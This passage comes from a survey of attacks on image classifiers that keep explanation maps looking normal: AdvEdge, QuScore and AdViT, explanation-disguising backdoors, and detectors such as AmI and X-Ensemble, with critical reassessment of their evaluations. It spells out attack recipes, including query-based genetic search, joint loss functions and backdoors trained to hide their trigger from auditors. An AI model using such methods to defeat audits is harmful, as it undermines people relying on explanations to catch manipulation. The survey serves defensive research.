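Abdukhamidov and colleagues tried this on a scene-recognition app from Google Play. They used the app's model to label ImageNet training images, with 1,300 images per class, and trained two substitute models. The perturbations fooled the substitutes on more than 60% and 70% of images, and the app on about 30% and 50%. The test used only 30 images, so the app was fooled on roughly 9 and 15 of them.

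The app doesn't produce attribution maps, so this test couldn't show whether the attack preserved an explanation. In a second test, the researchers played both roles and used ResNet-50 as the target. The perturbation fooled it about 60% of the time, and the CAM maps had an IoU above 0.6. They infer that the app's maps would also have stayed similar if it had an interpreter. This is a guess, because the app and ResNet-50 are different models and the perturbation was less effective against the app.

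### A substitute followed by queries

The group's other black-box attacks start with an existing substitute, such as another ImageNet network, and then use queries to adapt the images to the target. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, present a short version for CAM. A longer version, QuScore, appears in Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. Both use a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and slightly alters candidate solutions:

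1. Use AdvEdge on the substitute and its interpreter to make several altered versions of the image.
2. Pick two versions at random and query the target with both. The "winner" is the one that gives the target the higher loss for the correct class.
3. Combine their noise into a new version, taking each value from the winner with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from the loser.
4. Reverse the sign of each noise value with a probability of 0.0001, which affects about 15 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image.
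5. Stop if the target misclassifies the new version. Otherwise, replace the loser with it and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 never exceed the perturbation budget, because each new value comes from one of two allowed values and reversing its sign doesn't change its size.

Steps 2 to 5 don't use the attribution map. The attack preserves the map on the substitute, and the genetic search then uses only the target's predictions. The attacker assumes that an image that preserves the substitute's map will also preserve the target's, but can't check this without access to the interpreter's output. Abdukhamidov and colleagues deliberately include the losing candidate's noise because they think combining only the strongest candidates makes the attack easier to spot in the map.

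In the short version, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-50 each served as the substitute for the other on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack fooled DenseNet-169 on 99% of them with an average of 210 queries, and ResNet-50 on 100% with an average of 189. The structural similarity between the original and altered images was 0.80. QuScore extended the test to four networks, the CAM and gradient interpreters, and the CIFAR images. It succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with an average of about 150 queries, and the similarity of the maps was above 80%.

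AttaXAI, the explanation-only attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, used 50,000 queries per image. It started without a substitute network and had to move each map towards the map of an unrelated image. The query-based joint attacks start with images that already fool a similar network, so the images often need only a few more adjustments to fool the target. Their low query counts therefore depend on a good substitute. In the ImageNet tests, the substitute and the target had learned the same classes from the same data, which an attacker on a private medical system couldn't count on.

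### Attacks on classifiers and explanations in cybersecurity

Security researchers studied black-box attacks on explanations before the image attacks adopted genetic search. In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) attacked gradient-based explanations of models for three security datasets. Some of their attacks misled both the classifier and the explanation, and others misled only the explanation.

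In the follow-up paper *Adversarial XAI methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa turned to counterfactual explanations, which describe an alternative input that would have received a different decision. These explanations help an attacker more directly than attribution maps do, since they show a change that flips the outcome as well as the features that matter. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) continued this research on attacks against explanations in security applications.

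### AdViT draws on every block of a vision transformer

The image attacks described so far targeted convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead splits an image into patches and passes them through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer updates each patch with information from the others, and a small network then processes each patch. A final layer, the classification head, turns the output of the last block into class scores.

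Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, adapted the joint attack to these models and called it AdViT. An ordinary attack looks only at the final prediction. AdViT also connects the head to the output of every earlier block, which gives one prediction per block without any retraining. Let $P_y^{(j)}$ be the probability of the original class $y$ according to block $j$, out of $n$ blocks. The attack then solves

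$$\min_{x^*} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_y^{(j)}(x^*) + \lambda \sum_i w_i \big( I_i(x^*) - I_i(x) \big)^2 ,$$

within the usual budget of 0.031. The first term lowers the probability of the correct class at every block, and the second keeps the map close to the original. The weights $w_i$ could emphasise certain patches, but the simplest version sets them all to 1. (The paper prints the first term with a minus sign. Minimising that version would make the classifier more confident in the correct class, so the sign must be an error.)

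The formula suggests one reason why the extra predictions might help. The derivative of $\log P_y$ with respect to the score of class $y$ is $1 - P_y$. If the last block gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, this derivative is only 0.01, so the map loss can easily outweigh this term. An earlier block with a probability of 0.30 gives a derivative of 0.70. But the head was never trained on the earlier blocks' outputs, so the attack may use part of its budget on predictions that don't affect the final answer.

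AdViT targets two interpreters made for transformers. The first, Transformer Interpreter, starts with the attention matrix of each block, which records how much each patch draws on every other patch. It weights these entries by their gradients and by a relevance score $R$, removes negative values, and averages over the parallel "heads" of the attention layer:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = \mathrm{Id} + \operatorname{mean}_h \big( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \big)^+ , \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(n)} .$$

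Multiplying the matrices traces the prediction back through all the blocks to the image patches. The identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ represents the connections that carry each patch past the attention layer unchanged. If a block's attention contributes nothing, its matrix is the identity and the relevance passes through unchanged.

The other interpreter, IA-RED², works inside the classifier. It divides the blocks into groups and puts a small module before each group to score the patches. The classifier drops patches that score below a threshold, such as 0.5, from the later groups, and the scores also serve as the map. The map therefore affects the prediction directly, whereas most interpreters only describe a prediction the classifier has already made. An attacker who preserves these scores also leaves the classifier with largely the same patches, and so must change the prediction through the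 content of those patches.

### AdViT's results with full access

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested nine transformers from four families on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly with over 70% confidence. With full access, AdViT changed the prediction every time. The table compares the models' average confidence in the wrong class under AdViT and ADV².

| Model family | Transformer Interpreter: AdViT | Transformer Interpreter: ADV² | IA-RED²: AdViT | IA-RED²: ADV² |
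|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (3 models) | 0.65–0.78 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.36–0.45 | 0.17–0.19 |
| Swin (2 models) | 0.95–0.98 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.25–0.29 |
| T2T-ViT (2 models) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.20–0.26 |
| ViT (2 models) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.38–0.40 |

The confidence of "up to 98%" in the paper's abstract comes from one model, Swin-L, with Transformer Interpreter. On DeiT-S with IA-RED², the average confidence was 36%. The maps had an IoU above 0.8 with the originals for all nine models and both interpreters. ADV² and AdvEdge scored lower.

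AdViT's lead over ADV² is the best available evidence that using every block helps, since the two losses are otherwise similar. But the comparison attacks may not have run at full strength. Ordinary PGD reached a confidence of only 0.55 to 0.60 on these models. PGD doesn't have to preserve the map, so with enough steps and a suitable loss it should reach at least as high a confidence as a joint attack.

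### AdViT's results with queries only

For black-box targets, AdViT uses the same genetic search as QuScore, starting from five altered images made on a substitute transformer. Without the search, these images often fail on a different model. They transfer well within a family, with up to 86% success between the two ViT models, but images made on T2T-ViT-7 fooled ViT-B only 15% of the time.

The search raised the success rate against ViT-B from 40% to 100% for images from DeiT-B, and from 15% to 94% for images from T2T-ViT-7. Over all 28 combinations of substitute, target and interpreter, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100% and the average number of queries from 120 to 197. The abstract's claim of 100% success in the black-box setting holds for only three of these combinations. The 76% confidence given in the abstract is also the highest value, and the lowest is 50%.

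Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared AdViT with the Square attack, which changes random squares in the image and keeps those that weaken the prediction. The Square attack fooled the two ViT models 87% and 89% of the time, using 405 and 420 queries. Its explanation maps had an IoU of about 0.40 with the originals, compared with about 0.80 for AdViT. The difference in the maps is more meaningful than the difference in queries, because only AdViT has a substitute model to reduce the number of queries it needs.

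The researchers also attacked four published models through their programming interfaces, always with DeiT-B as the substitute.

| Target | Success without search | Success with search | Average queries | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (Google) | 37% | 85% | 205 | 0.30 |
| Swin-T (Microsoft) | 47% | 100% | 192 | 0.26 |
| MIT-B3 (Nvidia) | 42% | 91% | 199 | 0.22 |
| Vision Perceiver (DeepMind) | 22% | 73% | 218 | 0.24 |

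The results for these models don't include map similarity, so they show that the attack changes predictions through a public interface but not that it preserves explanations there. The low confidence could also reveal the attack, because a user who saw a clear photograph with a top class at 26% might well be suspicious, even if the map looked normal.

### One research group and few independent checks

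AdvEdge, SingleADV, the two query-based attacks and AdViT come from one research group, based mainly at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and Loyola University Chicago. Abdukhamidov is the first author of all five papers. The group has published its code for SingleADV and AdViT, but no independent team seems to have published a replication of the figures. Most of the comparisons with earlier attacks rely on the group's own runs of those attacks. Its run of ADV² gave much weaker results for two interpreters than the original paper reported.

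Other teams have also built attacks that change a prediction and keep the map similar. In 2022, Zhan and colleagues published a black-box joint attack that preserved CAM and Grad-CAM maps on convolutional networks, as Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge. The chest X-ray studies by Zhang, Chao and colleagues found the same weakness in seven interpreters. The weakness is therefore well established, but the exact query counts and the advantage of one attack over another are much less certain.

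### Training a model to hide its own trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, in which case it predicts the class the attacker chose. An attribution map can expose an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker can also train the model to give a misleading map.

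The attacker starts with a well-trained network and continues its training on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $I_\theta(x)$ its map. The loss for each image is

$$(1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \, d\big( I_\theta(x),\, r_x \big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss for the label $y$, $r_x$ is the map that the attacker wants for this image, and $d$ measures the difference between two maps. This closely resembles the loss of ADV², but training changes the weights of the network instead of the pixels of one image.

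For clean images, the attacker uses the correct label and the original network's map as targets, so the network seems unchanged. The type of attack depends on the labels and target maps the attacker chooses for images with the trigger.

| Attack | Label for images with the trigger | Target map for images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled explanation | Correct class | A pattern that the attacker chooses |
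| Red herring | Attacker's class | A misleading or uninformative pattern |
| Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original network's map for that image |

Of the three, only full disguise has the same outcome as a joint attack that preserves the map. It is also the most demanding, because the network must produce a suitable map for each image instead of learning one fixed pattern. The attacker replaces ReLU with softplus during the search and restores ReLU afterwards, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in their explanation-only attack.

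A small example shows how a trigger can control a prediction without appearing in the map. Take the earlier linear classifier, which predicts class A when $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. Add a feature $z$ that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the attacker change the score to

$$S(x, z) = 2x_1 - x_2 - \max(0,\, 4z - 1) + \max(0,\, 4z - 3).$$

For the input (0.4, 0.5), the score is 0.3 without the trigger and −1.7 with it, so the trigger changes the prediction from A to B. The two added terms are flat near $z = 0$ and their slopes cancel near $z = 1$, so the gradient is (2, −1, 0) in both cases. The trigger's value in the gradient map is therefore zero, even though the trigger alone causes the wrong prediction.

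Integrated gradients would expose this backdoor. With a baseline of zero, they give (0.8, −0.5, −2) for the input with the trigger, so the trigger's attribution is by far the largest in magnitude. Completeness requires the attributions to account for the drop in the score, and here only the trigger's entry can do so. An attacker who expects this interpreter would have to train the network to fool it.

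### What the backdoors achieved

Noppel and colleagues found that these backdoors worked on three types of interpreters: gradient maps, class activation maps, and methods that pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. One model could hold several triggers, each with its own target map. Full disguise also defeated backdoor detectors that look for the trigger in the explanation. Earlier explanation-only attacks on models, such as the retraining by Heo and colleagues, changed the maps for ordinary inputs, but a backdoored model gives normal maps unless the input contains the trigger. An auditor who tests it on clean images may therefore find nothing wrong.

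An attacker is sometimes better off changing the explanation than preserving it. If an Android malware detector labels a malicious app "benign" but its explanation still points to the malicious features, an analyst will notice the contradiction. Noppel and colleagues therefore consider full disguise, which preserves the original explanation, practically useless in this setting. They instead used a red herring, which made the explanation for a malicious app with the trigger highlight harmless features. A joint attack on the input would face the same problem if it preserved the original explanation.

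The backdoor attacker must control the training process or replace the finished model. This is realistic when a company outsources training or when an intruder reaches the system that stores the model. Noppel's 2026 dissertation introduces composite attacks, which require less control. Before training, the attacker plants manipulated examples in the data, and the model learns an ordinary backdoor from them. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an input to change the prediction, and a small perturbation optimised for that input to control the explanation map.

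Once the trigger has fixed the prediction, the second part of a composite attack is essentially an explanation-only attack. The attacker no longer has to balance two conflicting goals from the start, as in ADV², but must still keep the perturbation from disabling the trigger.

| Attack | Access before deployment | Access during the attack | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEdge, AdViT with full access | None | Gradients of the classifier and interpreter | A full optimisation |
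| QuScore, AdViT with queries | None | A substitute with its interpreter, and the target's class scores | An optimisation on the substitute and usually 100 to 200 queries |
| SingleADV | None | Gradients of the target, or a substitute trained on its answers | Add a stored perturbation |
| Full-disguise backdoor | Control of training or of the finished model | Ability to alter the input | Add the trigger |
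| Composite attack | Ability to plant training data | Ability to alter the input and optimise its map | Add the trigger and optimise a perturbation |

A full-disguise backdoor needs the most access, but only once. Afterwards, anyone who knows the trigger can use it without gradients, queries or technical skill. The backdoor also leaves evidence in the model's weights, which a defender can compare with a trusted copy or try to repair. An input-only attack leaves the model unchanged, so the altered input may be the only evidence.

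## Detecting joint attacks and training against them, 2018 to 2026

Defences that use explanations take two forms. Detectors examine how the classifier reached its prediction and reject inputs for which that process looks unusual. Training methods change the classifier or the interpreter so that an attack either fails or is visible in the explanation map.

A test of a detector or a training defence means little unless the attacker knew about the defence. An attacker who doesn't know about a detector won't try to avoid it, whereas a joint attacker deliberately tries to control the explanation. Most published detection rates were measured against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

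### Comparing a face classifier with an altered copy

Tao, Ma and colleagues based a detector called AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") on their argument about recognisable features. It tests whether a face classifier relies on neurons that respond to the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed a lot. They then pasted the original nose into other photographs and noted which neurons hardly changed. The neurons on both lists are the "witnesses" for the nose, and ten photographs were enough to find them.

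AmI then runs a second copy of the classifier with the witnesses' responses strengthened and those of other highly active neurons weakened. If the two versions identify different people, AmI flags the photograph. The change should alter a prediction based on imperceptible noise but not one based on visible features.

In tests with seven kinds of attack, AmI flagged an average of 94% of the adversarial images and 9.91% of the unaltered ones. None of the attacks was designed with the detector in mind. False alarms would be a problem even if attackers didn't know about the detector. If 10 out of 10,000 photographs were adversarial, AmI would catch about nine of them and raise about 990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

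Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. Without taking AmI into account, Carlini picked a random wrong identity and altered a photograph until the original classifier chose that identity with high confidence. The image evaded detection if AmI's second copy of the classifier gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, Carlini tried again. Every attack eventually succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts and with a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one.

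The two results are roughly compatible. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%. AmI would then stop about 97% of single attempts, which is close to the original figures, but it would still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker would need a way to find out whether an image has passed, and a long run of rejected images might attract attention. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI to be much more efficient.

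### One setting that decides the result

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran both studies and found that AmI depends heavily on a setting called β. AmI multiplies the activation of each witness neuron by

$$2.15 - e^{-z/\beta},$$

where $z$ is the distance of the activation from the minimum, in standard deviations. For $z = 2$, the factor is 1.18 with the published setting of β = 60 and 1.48 with β = 5. A smaller β therefore makes the second copy differ more from the original classifier.

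Ma and Ye couldn't reproduce the published detection rates with β = 60, but they matched those rates exactly when they chose a different β for each attack.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Rerun with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
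| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative version of the same method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

This doesn't prove that Tao and colleagues tuned β this way, but a defender can't choose the best setting for each attack without knowing which attack is coming.

Ma and Ye also used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 altered photographs. The table shows what AmI did with them at two settings.

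| Original classifier and AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction, not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct prediction, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong prediction, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong prediction, not flagged | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β = 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier. Ma and Ye present this as a 100% detection rate, but AmI also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier got right, or 92%. It caught every attack because it rejected nearly everything. (These weren't untouched photographs, since the attack had altered them without success, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be different.)

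Another reason the run with β = 60 is hard to interpret is that it covers only 4,264 images, of which 13 fooled the classifier. Changing β doesn't affect the original classifier, so if both runs used the same images, the β = 60 run left out 1,307 of the 1,320 successful attacks.

An earlier version of the study, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023), concluded that AmI still works against Carlini's attack with a different β. That conclusion rested on four images, with no count of false alarms, and the later counts undermine it. Ma and Ye also found that detection varied with the operating system and software framework, although their examples include at most four successful attacks per system.

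### Masking the highlighted pixels

AmI looks at neurons and doesn't produce an attribution map. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) use integrated gradients to compute an attribution map for the predicted class, set the pixels with the highest attributions to the baseline colour, and run the classifier again. If replacing only a few pixels changes the label, they treat the image as adversarial.

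The method assumes that a normal prediction depends on many pixels and an adversarial one on a few. Suppose ten features each add 0.1 to the lead of the predicted class. Masking one reduces the lead from 1.0 to 0.9, and the label stays the same. In an adversarial image, one feature might add 0.9 while the other nine together subtract 0.7. The lead is 0.2, and masking the top feature lowers it to −0.7, so the label changes.

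On ImageNet, Jha and colleagues masked the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attributions.

| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign method, three budgets | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| "Banana" patch | 99.71% |
| "Toaster" patch | 98.14% |
| "Baseball" patch | 99.20% |

The patches were easiest to detect because most of the highest attributions fell on the patch itself. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so their images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where almost any further change can flip the label. This may explain their high detection rates. If so, the test partly measures how narrowly an attack succeeded, and an adversarial example that the classifier mislabels with more confidence would be harder to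 detect.

The same test would also reject a third of ordinary photographs. Masking fewer pixels reduces these false alarms. With 0.1% of pixels masked, the label changed for 18% of unaltered images.

To save time, the method tests only the image with all of the selected pixels masked. Jha and colleagues justify this with a theorem that assumes masking more pixels with positive attributions can only lower the classifier's support for a class. A neural network can violate this assumption. If masking one pixel changes the label and masking a second changes it back, the detector will miss the change.

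An informed attacker could also spread the evidence across many features. In the ten-feature example, if each feature contributed 0.02 to an adversarial lead of 0.2, masking the top feature would leave a lead of 0.18, and the image would pass. The attacker could instead keep the decisive pixels out of the map, as Subramanya and colleagues did for Grad-CAM with their hidden patches. Jha and colleagues tested neither approach. They argue that an attack must deceive both the classifier and the attribution analysis to succeed, and conclude that current attacks could not do this. Zhang and colleagues had published an attack on both a few months earlier, although it wasn't aimed at integrated gradients.

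### Training a detector to recognise unusual explanations

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, train a neural network to distinguish normal from adversarial images by their explanations. They compute SHAP values for the neurons just before the classifier's final layer, where each neuron represents a high-level feature of the image. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 such neurons and ten classes, this gives 640 numbers per image, which they call a signature. The detection network takes this signature as its input.

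In one example, an attack makes the classifier label a car as a cat. The signature of the altered image shares some features with those of ordinary cars and some with those of ordinary cats. This mixture is unusual, so the detector can learn to recognise it.

The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on it, the overall AUC was almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973, so the detector had learned more than features specific to the attacks it was trained on.

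Fidel and colleagues left attacks designed to evade the detector for future work. They consider such attacks difficult because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable. This protection looks weak. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons, and for a weighted sum of independent features the SHAP value has a simple formula:

$$\phi_{i,c} = w_{i,c}\,(a_i - \bar a_i),$$

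where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $\bar a_i$ is its average activation and $w_{i,c}$ is its weight for class $c$. If the signatures explain the class scores before the softmax, an attacker can use this formula to calculate how each pixel affects the signature. PGD could then lower the detector's suspicion and change the prediction at the same time.

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for vision transformers that relies on differences between the regions a transformer attends to in normal and adversarial images. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 for each of six common attacks. The AdViT attack would be a harder test, since it keeps a map derived from attention close to the original.

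### Checking several interpreters at once

Images that ADV² optimised for one interpreter usually produced suspicious maps on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several interpreters of different types, so that an attacker has to produce normal-looking maps on all of them. They point out two unsolved problems.

Interpreters disagree about ordinary images as well as adversarial ones, so a defender needs a rule for combining their warnings. Suppose each of four interpreters wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, independently of the others. If one warning is enough to reject an image, the defender rejects 18.5% of ordinary images. Requiring all four to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but an attacker then only has to keep one interpreter's map looking normal.

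The second problem is that the attacker can add all the maps to the loss:

$$-\log P_t(x^*) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \lVert I_k(x^*) - I_k(x) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $I_k$ is the map from interpreter $k$. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this attack, so the poor transfer between interpreters doesn't show how much protection a combination would give. They did adapt ADV² to a standard detector that compares predictions before and after filtering the image, and detection rates fell sharply with little effect on the maps.

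Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, built X-Ensemble, a system of this type. It uses four interpreters: the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the class score backwards through the layers). For each interpreter, a separate neural network learns to recognise the explanation maps of adversarial images. A fifth network takes the image itself as input. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, combines the five outputs.

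When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, X-Ensemble had an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanation maps added little on Fashion-MNIST, where the network that used only the image already scored 0.96 to 1.00. They helped more on CIFAR-10, where the image-only network scored 0.83 against DeepFool and the full system 0.98. Against attacks made on a substitute classifier, the full system's AUC on CIFAR-10 was as low as 0.79.

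Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the detector. They describe the random forest as hard to attack because it has no gradient, so they attacked the individual networks and passed the resulting images to the whole system. Between 26% and 45% of these images escaped detection. Only about 10% of those that escaped fooled the classifier, which they take as evidence that deceiving both the detector and the classifier is very hard.

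The attack seems too weak to support this. The classifier mislabelled 8% of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images and 14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a rate of 10% is about what one would expect from images that weren't designed to fool it. A fair test would have used a combined loss, as ADV² does. The lack of a gradient isn't a strong barrier, because an attacker can search by trial and error, as the query-based joint attacks do.

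The transfer results also show that some of the interpreters add little variety. On Fashion-MNIST, 93% of the images made to evade the network for integrated gradients also evaded the one for relevance propagation. The chest X-ray study by Zhang, Chao and colleagues likewise found that attacks on one gradient-based map often preserved others.

X-Ensemble tries to repair the images it flags. It adds random noise to some of the pixels with high attributions, since an attacker is likely to have changed these. It then passes the result to a classifier trained on such repaired images. In a preliminary test, setting the 5% of pixels with the highest attributions to zero reduced the success rates of three attacks from 100% to between 64% and 67%. The full system raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method from 24% to 55%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86% to 82%.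 Like the detection method of Jha and colleagues, this repair works only if the attribution map highlights the pixels that cause the error.

### Smoothed maps and maps that contrast two classes

A defender can also change how the interpreter computes the map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and their own β-smoothing made maps harder to change with attacks that target only the explanation.

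Smoothing helps a joint attacker who wants to keep the original map, because it removes fine detail that the attacker would otherwise have to restore. Consistent with this, the X-ray study's joint attacks on ResNet-152 preserved SmoothGrad maps slightly better than plain gradient maps.

Maps that contrast two classes seem more promising, because they show why one class beat another. If the interpreter is complete, the entries of

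$$C(x) = I(x, y) - I(x, y')$$

add up to the classification margin. A successful attack makes the margin zero or negative, so the map for this fixed pair of classes must change by at least the original margin.

The guarantee applies only if the viewer keeps comparing the same two classes in the same order. Software would more naturally contrast the predicted class with its closest rival, but an attack reverses their roles. In the earlier example, where an attack swaps the maps (4, 1) and (1, 0), the contrast in favour of the predicted class is (3, 1) both before and after the attack.

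### Training the interpreter to react

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method called adversarial interpretation distillation (AID) for interpreters that are themselves trained networks, such as the mask network RTS. During training, they run ADV² on each image and compare the two maps. The training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{map}}(x) - \lVert I(x) - I(x^*) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is the interpreter's usual loss and $x^*$ is the image from ADV². The minus sign rewards the network for giving the altered image a different map. AID leaves the classifier as it is, so the attack can still change the prediction. The aim is to make the attack visible.

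They first tested the retrained interpreter with random noise strong enough to make the classifier mislabel 3% or 30% of the images. On the mislabeled images, its maps changed much more than the ordinary interpreter's. Then they ran ADV² against both versions. The attack kept the ordinary interpreter's maps close to the originals, but not the retrained one's. On unaltered images, the two versions produced nearly the same maps.

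This is better evidence than most detectors have, because the attack was designed to control the explanation. But the interpreter had been trained on attacks of the same type, and an attacker might use a different loss, more steps or another kind of alteration, such as shifting pixels sideways.

A more basic limitation is that AID rewards any difference between the maps, whether or not the new map is correct. RTS doesn't use the classifier after training, so it might just learn to recognise the noise that ADV² leaves and produce an unusual map. This would help detect attacks, but the new map wouldn't necessarily show which pixels caused the wrong prediction.

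### Training the classifier to keep its maps stable

Boopathy and colleagues take the opposite approach and train the classifier so that small changes to the image have little effect on the maps. By the half-margin bound, maps that are stable enough for both classes also protect the prediction, so this training can hinder a joint attacker even though it keeps the maps similar.

A defender doesn't know which class the attacker will choose. Boopathy and colleagues therefore include all the wrong classes and give more weight to those that the classifier considers likely for the altered image $x^*$:

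$$\tilde D = \tfrac12 \lVert I(x,y) - I(x^*,y) \rVert_1 + \tfrac12 \sum_{c \ne y} P_c(x^*)\, \lVert I(x,c) - I(x^*,c) \rVert_1 .$$

If an attack raises the probability of "fish" to 90%, a change in the "fish" map gets a weight of 0.9. The training loss is the usual classification loss on the unaltered image plus $\gamma \tilde D$, with $\gamma = 0.01$. One version, Int, uses the altered image that changes the maps most, and the other, Int2, uses the one that raises the classification loss most. Both use CAM maps, which take little compute.

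Standard adversarial training also generates altered images, but it trains the classifier to label them correctly and does not use the maps. The table compares accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack. Training used budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: 8/255 | CIFAR-10: 10/255 | MNIST: unaltered | MNIST: 0.3 | MNIST: 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
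| Normal | 76.5% | 6% | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 72% | 17% | 8.5% | 98% | 89% | 0% |
| Int, original class only | 68.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Int | 73.5% | 27% | 21% | 95% | 79% | 14% |
| Int2 | 69% | 29% | 22% | 95% | 84.5% | 38.5% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 95.5% | 84% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, stable maps gave better protection than adversarial training, and combining the two was better still. On MNIST, adversarial training worked better at the perturbation limit used for training but failed completely at a limit of 0.4, where the versions with stable maps kept some of their accuracy. Stabilising only the original class's map gave little protection, which is consistent with the theory.

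The accuracy figures come from 200 test images, so an accuracy of 27% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Int beat adversarial training by 20 images on CIFAR-10, and Int2 and adversarial training differed by nine on MNIST. The networks also seem undertrained. The normal one classified 76.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the classifier used by Fidel and colleagues reached 93.39%. A better-trained baseline might narrow or reverse the gap.

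The method reduced accuracy on unaltered images more on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. Int scored 66% on these images, compared with 79% for adversarial training. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, Int was 28% accurate and adversarial training was 7% accurate. Both used a budget of only 0.003 in training, so these attacks were far stronger than the ones they were trained on.

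The maps also changed less under explanation-only attacks. At 8/255 on Restricted ImageNet, the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps was 0.67 with normal training, 0.88 with adversarial training and 0.95 with Int. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Boopathy and colleagues tested attacks not used in training, such as artificial snow and changes to the JPEG compression. Int and Int2 did about as well as adversarial training against these attacks, but not consistently better.

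These tests measured attacks on the prediction and attacks on the map separately. A joint attack must change the prediction, so it can't succeed on an image where no change within the budget fools the classifier. But even Int2 with adversarial training failed on about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The experiments don't show how the displayed maps for those images would look if the attacker tried to preserve them.

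A network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which also shrinks its maps, without becoming harder to attack. The classification loss discourages this because smaller scores make the classifier less confident. Still, a low penalty doesn't by itself show that a network is robust, so accuracy under attack matters more.

### Stable maps and correct maps

A map is stable if it changes little when the image changes slightly, and correct if it highlights the pixels that the classifier relies on. The two properties are independent. For example, an interpreter that highlights the border of every image is perfectly stable but gives the viewer no information about the decision. Heo, Joo and Moon trained networks to produce almost exactly this kind of map.

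An explanation can also change sharply and still be correct. In the earlier example, where the score is the larger of two features, a tiny change to the input can reverse the gradient map, yet both maps are correct. Smoothing makes the map stable, but the smoothed map credits both features even though only one affects the score for any given input.

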